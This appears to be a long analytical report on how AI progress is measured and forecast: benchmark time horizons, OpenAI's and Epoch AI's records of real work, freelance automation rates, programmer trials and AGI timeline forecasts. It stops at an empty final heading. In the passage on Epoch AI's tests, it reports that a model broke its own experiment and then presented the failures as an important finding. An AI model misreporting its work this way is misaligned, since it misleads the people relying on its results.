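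The growth rate depends heavily on how long it takes to check each attempt at a task. Suppose training takes a million attempts. If a computer can check each one in a second, it will finish in under 12 days. If an expert needs half an hour for each, checking them all takes 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. For some decisions, even unlimited experts wouldn't help. It may take months to see whether a research direction was a good choice, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome.

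The timing fits this explanation. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl described the gains of 2025 as striking in fields where answers are easy to verify. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, the best score rose from about 5% to 25% between the start of the year and October. These gains came largely without bigger training runs, which suggests the training method mattered more than scale.

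The ability to check answers explains only part of the difference. A program can score OSWorld's tasks, yet horizons there were far shorter than in programming. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found that more than 75% involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the model had planned the right steps. Poor perception may therefore explain much of why the horizons were short, while automatic scoring helps explain why they grew as fast as in software. Poor perception is still an incomplete explanation, since models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's structure without having to find things in an image.

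For progress to accelerate, developers also have to choose to train on a task. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, even though its results are easy to check. Developers do care a great deal about driving, and success is clear, but a failed attempt on a real road can kill someone.

### Whether the gains carry over

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that METR's graph covers software development, not general intelligence. For example, he says a 16-hour time horizon on software tasks doesn't imply that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. He attributes much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results, rather than to larger models. If he is right, progress should be fastest where such tools can do part of the work, and success there would be a poor guide to other fields.

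The video results count partly against his example, since a much older model could already answer two-thirds of the questions about videos of up to an hour. But picking the right answer is easier than holding a conversation about a plot. METR reports that even on software, models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. So some of what a model learns from automatic checks evidently doesn't carry over to other work in the same field.

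The case for some carry-over is that models improved broadly, both at designing evaluations, a task no program can grade, and at answering exam questions in fields far from programming. Neither result is decisive, because developers may have trained directly on similar material, and a program can check exam answers even when the subject is history.

The two sides could accept all this evidence and still disagree about the future, because a gap in level can persist or widen. METR acknowledges that it doesn't know which is true of the gap between benchmarks and real tasks. The table shows how much the answer matters. In it, checkable tasks start with an 8-hour horizon that doubles every four months, and other tasks start with a one-hour horizon.

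| Time from now | Checkable tasks | Other tasks, doubling every 4 months | Other tasks, doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 64 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 years | 512 hours | 64 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 years | 4,096 hours | 512 hours | 8 hours |

In the third column, other tasks are always one year behind. In the last column, the gap grows from 8-fold to 512-fold, and after three years these tasks have only reached the level where the checkable tasks started. Both cases start from the same values, so we can't distinguish them with a single comparison. We need repeated measurements of the same hard-to-check work, such as the records of actual use from which Naam concludes that the gap is widening.

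### Combining the rates

Calculating a single growth rate for AI requires combining different fields, and the method of combining them can change the result more than the data do. For example, two fields might start at the same level, with one doubling every 4 months, like software, and the other every 20 months, like Tesla's driving.

| Way of combining them | Growth in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
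|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two horizons | 4.8x | 7.0x | 7.8x |
| Average of their logarithms | 3.5x | 3.5x | 3.5x |
| Slower field only | 1.5x | 1.5x | 1.5x |

When two fields grow exponentially at different rates, their simple average appears to grow faster than exponentially. The faster field accounts for more and more of the total, so the average gradually takes on its growth rate. Averaging the logarithms gives steady exponential growth, but at a rate that neither field has.

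The number of fields is also a choice, because any field can be divided into smaller ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that even within AI research at a single company, success ranges from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing some kinds of code. METR cites Tamay Besiroglu's observation that chess engines plausibly have time horizons of years. Including chess would greatly raise the average without making any general-purpose model more capable.

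How soon AI can automate a whole job depends mostly on the necessary skills it masters last. METR makes this point about fully automating AI research and the wider economy, but its benchmarks leave out most of those skills. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, yet hardly any of the tasks behind these doubling times involve supervising a team or caring for a patient.

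## Performance on real work

Some organisations now publish records of how AI does on the work their staff give it. These records cover things that most benchmarks leave out, such as vague instructions, unfamiliar internal software and results that only a colleague can judge. But they are harder to interpret, because staff choose which tasks to hand over, and those choices may change from month to month.

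### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has the most detailed records. It tracks how often its coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. In November 2026 OpenAI reported these estimates for tasks that the agents completed on their own:

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
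| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The task lengths are estimates, not measured times. In its first report of this kind, in September, OpenAI said that an AI agent had classified the outcome of each task. The company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could greatly change the success rate. If 37 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 43 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

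Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with two more from the November report, as cited by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
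| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Success rates differed less between broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

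When rates differ this much between tasks, the overall rate can rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose they do only two kinds of work, and always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference-code tasks:

| | Monitoring | Inference code | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier mix | 20% of tasks | 80% of tasks | 36% |
| Later mix | 60% of tasks | 40% of tasks | 57% |

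OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed the mix in this way as the models improved. Its September report described a notable increase in monitoring work between January and August, which would have raised the overall success rate. But researchers had also started delegating higher-level tasks, which would have lowered it. Comparing only tasks of similar length removes part of this problem, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. The November figures are therefore good evidence that the agents became more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but weaker evidence of how much the models improved.

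The records also contain little evidence about choosing what to research. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output. Researchers told OpenAI that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had come mostly from people, although some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent.

### Naam's case against the benchmark charts

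The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks data from inside AI companies show that the usual charts are badly misleading. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates the 80% time horizon on real tasks at OpenAI and Google and compares it with the horizon the ECI would predict. The Google figure comes from a chart Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The third column follows from his ratios.

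| Company | 80% horizon on internal tasks | Benchmark-based estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 16 minutes | about 9 hours | 33 |
| Google | about 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41 |

Naam blames much of the difference on benchmark designers' preference for clear-cut tasks. In real work, researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests, and the agents' tools sometimes fail, so he raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for some of this messiness.

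A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of about 20 months if horizons on real work also double every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

OpenAI's four published success rates allow a rough check. Fitting METR's formula to the two rates for each month, with each range placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives these horizons:

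| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The 80% horizon matches Naam's figure closely, though he adjusted the data first, so the match is partly luck. It also grows very slowly, as he says. But the 50% horizon doubles in about five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend. The gap between the two horizons widened because success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This flattened the fitted curve, which puts the 80% horizon much further below the 50% horizon.

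This makes the 80% horizon a fragile estimate, since it uses results from tasks of several hours to describe 15-minute tasks. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes. Naam benefited from monthly results for several ranges of task length, but OpenAI changed its method between its two reports, and he had to choose how much to adjust for bad requests and broken tools.

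#### How much of the gap is about ability

Part of the 33-fold gap comes from comparing real tasks with an extrapolated nine-hour horizon at 80% success, which METR never measured. The longest horizon METR reported with its earlier tasks was 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, less than half the 33-fold ratio, though the models and dates differ.

The human times may also differ. The estimates at OpenAI may reflect how quickly its own specialists work. If those specialists are ten times faster than METR's generally skilled programmers, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could count as more than two and a half hours on METR's scale. Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, his benchmark-based estimates would still be three or four times too high.

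Failures unrelated to the model's ability also greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours on well-specified tasks, and its odds of success fall by 45% with each doubling of task length, as they did on average in METR's software tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 97 minutes. Now suppose that 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon falls to about 20 minutes. Naam says his conclusions hold under different assumptions about such failures. The size of his adjustment matters because even a modest share of impossible requests cuts the horizon in this example to about a fifth.

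Researchers may also have given harder work to more capable agents, which would hide some of the improvement, especially when progress was fast. Agents that fail most of the time can still be valuable, since someone who can quickly spot a failed attempt may be happy to try them anyway. When OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

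Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to expect a model with a nine-hour benchmark horizon to do nine hours of unsupervised office work. His claim that the gap is widening has less support, because it depends on the 80% level and on a few months of data. METR's estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before doesn't contradict him, because it also relies mostly on tasks that are easy to check.

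OpenAI's index results are consistent with only a modest speed-up. On its internal version of the ECI, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI finds an industry-wide rate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its own version of the index. Agents' working time rose 11-fold between May and October, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, but the index has so far shown no increase comparable to this growth in input.

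### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs

Epoch AI's staff measure AI progress, so they are well placed to judge whether a model can do that work. The researcher Anson Ho first tested this in February 2026 by giving AI some of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, one task was to analyse some data and write an article worth publishing. Claude Opus 4.5's draft looked reasonable at first, but had so many problems of style and accuracy that Ho would rather have started again. He put the chance of AI managing this task at 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by around the end of 2028.

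Another task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and its newsletter. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, transferred part of the article but had trouble with the footnotes. Few people would call this task intellectually demanding, yet Ho gave AI only a 10% chance of completing the whole task by the end of the year, even slowly.

In October the organisation tried again with six models and 11 tasks, which included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would also have to meet. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

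Some of the mistakes were errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' answers that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read comfortably, even though it had been given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. Both models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

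The requirements that AI still fails may be the hardest, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that it is 65% of the way to doing the job. All-or-nothing scoring also has the same effect here as on benchmarks. If a piece of work has ten independent requirements, a model that meets 65% of them on average will get everything right only about 1% of the time, while one that meets 97% will do so about 74% of the time. A manager who counts only finished work could therefore see almost no progress for a long time, and then very fast progress. One of Epoch AI's tasks is making basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. Removing tasks that AI has mastered keeps the average down. Adding one task with full marks to a set of 11 would raise an average of 65% to 68%.

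*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on a newer group of six models, including the two in the title, which led the ECI. None met the standard for an employee. This is clear evidence that leading a benchmark index doesn't guarantee acceptable work, at least at this one organisation. It can't show how fast the models are improving, because a model could go from meeting 65% of the requirements to 95% and still fall short.

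The test's advantage is that the people judging the work know what they need it for. But it covers few tasks and only one employer, which has high standards. People's first drafts often need revision too, so the fairest comparison would apply the same rubric to drafts by Epoch AI's staff.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design, audio and data analysis. In each project, human evaluators compare the AI's work with work that a paid professional produced for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores as of July 2026:

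| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the index launched in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The record rose from 6 of the index's 240 projects to 38 in about nine months, or one doubling every 3.4 months. That rate is close to the growth rate of METR's time horizons and much faster than Naam's argument would suggest. Because programs can't grade this work, the result is some of the best evidence that rapid progress extends beyond code and mathematics.

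The growth rate is much less certain than the ranking. Without Fable 5, the doubling time would be just over five months. Some of the gain may also come from the newer models' stronger supporting software. In July, even the best of these systems could have been expected to produce professional-quality work on fewer than one project in six.

AI models show a similar gap between partial and complete success on office work spread across many documents. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, imitates projects lasting several weeks and has models search thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more requirements than any other model, but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met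 even half the requirements.

According to The Decoder, stronger models also fail in less obvious ways. Weaker models overlook whole files or produce unusable work, while stronger ones cover the obvious points but miss details that can only be found by combining several sources. A better model may therefore make fewer mistakes, but they may take longer to find. Employers have to pay for the time people spend looking for them, which benchmarks don't measure.

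### Whether AI makes programmers faster

A randomised trial can measure how much time AI saves or adds by comparing how long people take with and without it. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bugs to fix and features to add, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

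The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

The result applies to programmers who knew their projects extremely well and to the tools of early 2025, mainly a code editor running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general, since a beginner, or an expert working on unfamiliar code, has more to gain from help. But the trial is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, including estimates by researchers at AI companies.

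METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference, although the change from the first trial suggests that the tools had improved.

METR considered these results unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted its help with, so the trial lost many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, which makes its effect harder to measure well in a controlled trial.

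In a larger-scale study of programming output, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Bottlenecks could explain why releases rose less than coding activity. A 180% increase means 2.8 times as much coding. If writing code made up 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while the rest took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. Testing, review and decisions about what to build would then limit the overall pace. Alternatively, some of the extra code may be of little use, or programmers may be making more small changes. Releases are closer than lines of code to what users want, but the download figures suggest that even releases may overstate the benefit.

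AI companies face the same problem when they measure their own research. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. The company acknowledges that its computing power also grew significantly, and that its researchers will spend more of their effort on the tasks hardest to automate as agents do the rest.

### Revenue and adoption

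Revenue is the fastest-growing measure in the economic data. Mowshowitz's *AI #190* reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $67 billion. In August 2025 the company had put that rate at just over $5 billion, so revenue grew more than tenfold in about a year.

The share of US firms using AI has grown far more slowly. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that it had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, an increase of about a fifth, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question.

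The two figures are compatible because existing customers can spend much more. If a company's customers increase by a fifth and each spends ten times as much, its revenue rises 12-fold. Heavy use can grow quickly. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, it rose from $11,000 to $23,000. A doubling in use doesn't imply that the agents became twice as capable.

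Competition and prices affect revenue too. A company can gain revenue by taking customers from a rival, with no change in what AI can do. If prices fall tenfold, customers can do ten times as much work for the same money. Revenue growth is good evidence that customers expect AI to be worth paying for, but a tenfold rise in revenue doesn't mean that AI has become ten times as capable.

The share of firms using AI is an even worse measure of ability, because it counts a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot the same as one that uses agents for most of its programming. User totals have the same flaw, including the more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses that OpenAI claims in The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. Firms also take time to approve new software, train staff and reorganise their work, so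 adoption can keep rising for years after a model is good enough, or even if models stop improving.

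## Forecasts of general AI

To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster has to choose a starting level and a target. For METR's time horizon, the waiting time is

months = T × log₂(target / starting level)

where T is the doubling time in months. The longest horizon METR reported with its older tasks was at least 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. A working month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12), which is 3.4 doublings away. That takes about 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's November update, and about 24 months if it doubles every seven, as in the original paper. Models would then complete half of all month-long software tasks of METR's kind by early 2027 or early 2028.

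Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to reach more ambitious milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used METR's trend to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut its estimate of the required 80% time horizon from three years to one. With a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, that change alone brings the predicted date forward by six or seven months.

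By August the group was unhappy with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If AI makes programmers U times as fast, the group extrapolates U − 1, the gain over working without AI. Going from twice as fast to nine times as fast, for example, would raise this gain from 1 to 8, which is three doublings. The speed-up is more directly related to the Automated Coder milestone than task length is. But companies often estimate it by asking their staff, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

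### When real work lags behind

Naam estimated that time horizons on real work at OpenAI were 33 times shorter than benchmarks implied. A gap of that size, if constant, would not change the growth rate but would delay the predicted date by about five doublings, or 18 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower one.

A growing gap is much more serious. If the benchmark horizon doubles every T months and the gap doubles every G months, the doubling time on real work is

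1 / (1/T − 1/G)

The table starts with a 16-hour benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months.

| Gap between benchmarks and real work | Doubling time on real work | Time until the horizon on real work is 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| Stays at 33-fold | 3.6 months | 30 months |
| Starts at 33-fold and doubles every 12 months | 5.1 months | 43 months |
| Starts at 33-fold and doubles every 4 months | 36 months | about 25 years |
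| Starts at 33-fold and doubles every 3.6 months | no growth | never |

Even a perfectly known benchmark trend would not determine which row applies. Naam's evidence that the gap is growing covers only a few months. Until there are longer records of real work, a constant gap is a reasonable but unproven working assumption.

### From long software tasks to general AI

Even an AI with a month-long time horizon on real software work would not be AGI, and one with a much longer horizon on easily checked work might not be either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades, and a 90% horizon of hours or days, on reasonably difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Such a model could rebuild a huge program against an existing set of tests and still be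 unable to run a small project for a customer whose requirements keep changing.

People who expect the trend to lead to general AI give two reasons. The simpler one is that a single general-purpose model improves at many tasks at once, so progress in software can be a rough guide to progress in other work. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on AlphaGo, made this case in September 2025. He predicted that models would work independently for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 confirms the first prediction, at least for tasks like METR's. The second prediction looks doubtful. In July the best agent matched professionals on fewer than one in six projects in the Remote Labor Index, and in November no model met Epoch AI's standard for an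 employee.

Alexander makes a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. In one sense, he writes, AI is already clever enough for most office jobs, since it can solve problems in quantum physics. It falls short because it gets confused, invents facts, doesn't act on its own initiative and has a poor grasp of its situation. He thinks these weaknesses are fading about as fast as time horizons are growing, but he calls this a subjective impression, and there is no measurement that could confirm it.

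The other reason is that AI could automate AI research and then develop the missing abilities itself. If so, it matters much less that METR's tasks are mostly software, because a large part of AI research is software work too. The current trend would only have to produce a model good enough at research to develop a successor that could learn nursing or management. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to speed up its own development in this way. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defined "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own.

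Anthropic has predicted general AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but judges it unlikely to come true. It also says that intermediate predictions from Anthropic would have helped. Without them, outsiders can't tell that a forecast is going wrong until the deadline.

This second argument depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. No program can grade those choices in advance. OpenAI's researchers said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its recent models, and Anthropic's staff described AI mainly as an assistant. The best reply is that AI can help before it matches the best researchers. Faster coding and analysis let people test more ideas, and the results can be used to train a model's judgment.

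#### Whether easily checked work is a guide to the rest

Marcus accepts that AI has become much better at writing software, which programs can check, but denies that we can predict from this when AI will be good at everything else. According to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, he dismissed *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, as science fiction.

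The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against him. People judge the AI's work on its freelance projects, and the highest score rose sixfold in nine months. That score is still low, but if he were right, we would expect slow growth too. In his favour, the rise depends heavily on one model, and freelance briefs are far more complete than the instructions people get in most jobs.

#### Whether missing abilities need new methods

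Yann LeCun argues that language models are the wrong kind of system for human-level intelligence. They learn mostly from text, and in his view they lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a proper model of the physical world. He can accept all the data on METR's chart and still reject the forecast, because he thinks the method behind the trend will never produce human-level intelligence.

Extending the curve can account for future changes of method, but only for abilities that are already improving. The curve already includes such changes. Reasoning models were a new approach in 2024, and progress sped up when they arrived. If researchers keep finding improvements of that size, a forecast can extend the curve without predicting what they will be. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories in the ten-part profile of general ability, so those scores give no doubling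 time to extrapolate.

Researchers disagree about whether current methods can lead to AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026. Asked what it would take to reach AGI, 52.4% said a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods were enough and 26.2% said they might be. Yet 66% also said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 19 of the researchers who said a breakthrough was needed must be in that 66%, so some who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't expect a long wait. The poll is too small to be strong evidence about the field as a whole.

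#### Whether capable AI changes the economy quickly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. This view is compatible with expecting month-long time horizons in 2027.

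Alexander separately forecasts the delay, which he calls the diffusion gap, between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable in them. AI could spread faster because it runs on computers that firms already own, and a capable enough system could help firms adopt it. He also points out that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of computer makers at the same stage.

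The small rise in the share of US firms using AI supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But AI companies don't have to wait for other firms to adopt AI before automating their own research. If the feedback argument is right, progress could speed up inside a few laboratories while most offices worked much as before. The objection is therefore strong against forecasts of sudden economic change but weaker against those of sudden technical change.

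### How the definition moves the date

Forecasts of "AGI" differ by decades, partly because forecasters use the term for different things. The table gives the date by which each forecaster or group thought the milestone they were forecasting had a 50% chance of being reached. For a group, this is the median of its members' answers.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | one system that passes a text-based Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
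| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | one system that passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, answers exam questions in many subjects, solves programming problems and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Alexander | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts survey, tasks | machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
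| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | the same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations | machines that can automate every occupation | 2098 |

Metaculus is a public forecasting site, and its forecasts here are from July 2026. In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. The forecast dates for the two questions are four years apart, and the harder question includes physical work, which language models alone can't do. Both questions consist of specific tests, so it will be fairly clear when a system has passed. But a system could pass all the "weakly general" tests and still be unable to hold down a job.

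The AI Impacts survey is the largest of these. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) explains that the organisers emailed nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 replies. Only about 10% of those invited responded. The results came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, so they had not seen METR's time horizons or any of the models of the past two years. People at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less than they used to.

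The survey's strangest result is the 56-year gap between its two dates. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. The organisers don't know why the answers differ so much, though they think definitions and wording contributed. Respondents may have pictured abstract problems when they read "task" and a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation". Changing the question moved the date by far more than any dispute over METR's doubling time would, since a month-long horizon arrives only a year later at the slow rate than at the fast one.

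The dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* assume that most of the institute's regular panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The panellists, who are AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests), gave a median 80% chance of that happening. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%. Without this assumption, the median would be later than the table shows.

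The standard is also very high. A model that outperformed 90% of lawyers, accountants and programmers but was a poor manager would not qualify. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the panel, found that most forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI companies. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts, which a single median does not show, came from disagreement between them, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

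At the other extreme, 22.3% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said that AGI already exists. The poll defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Henry Papadatos, the director of the French non-profit SaferAI, said the term "AGI" made sense when AI systems only played chess and Go, but no longer means the same thing now that systems are fairly general, HotNews.ro reports. Asking when AI will reach a specific standard at a specific ability is more useful for forecasting than asking when "AGI" will arrive.

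### The AI Futures Project's November update

The most dramatic recent forecast came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI.
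- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

All the forecasters expect the SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Only TED-AI is general AI in the usual sense. The SAR could be superhuman at research and mediocre at everything else, and the forecast depends on it quickly building something broader.

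METR's study was the biggest single reason for the change. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the SAR's arrival in several ways:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
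|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's speed-up of research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Use a simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain the acceleration | 2027 |
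| Use the group's own model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, because most of them start from METR's estimate or from figures that Anthropic supplied. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the change, as METR guessed, those figures imply that AI alone makes progress 1.24 or 2.6 times as fast. The lower figure is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz.

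Small changes in the assumptions also have large effects. The February 2027 date comes from simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later, because this implied slower growth than the model would otherwise have used. They say they published quickly because the matter was urgent and that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would undermine the main conclusions. They also could not say with confidence why their earlier model had been wrong, which is a good reason for caution because the same model produces one of the new dates.

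Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people are reacting too strongly to one report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months. His view seems better supported than the group's. METR's study is evidence of faster progress at one company, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining work depends on judgment that AI doesn't yet have.

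### How earlier forecasts turned out

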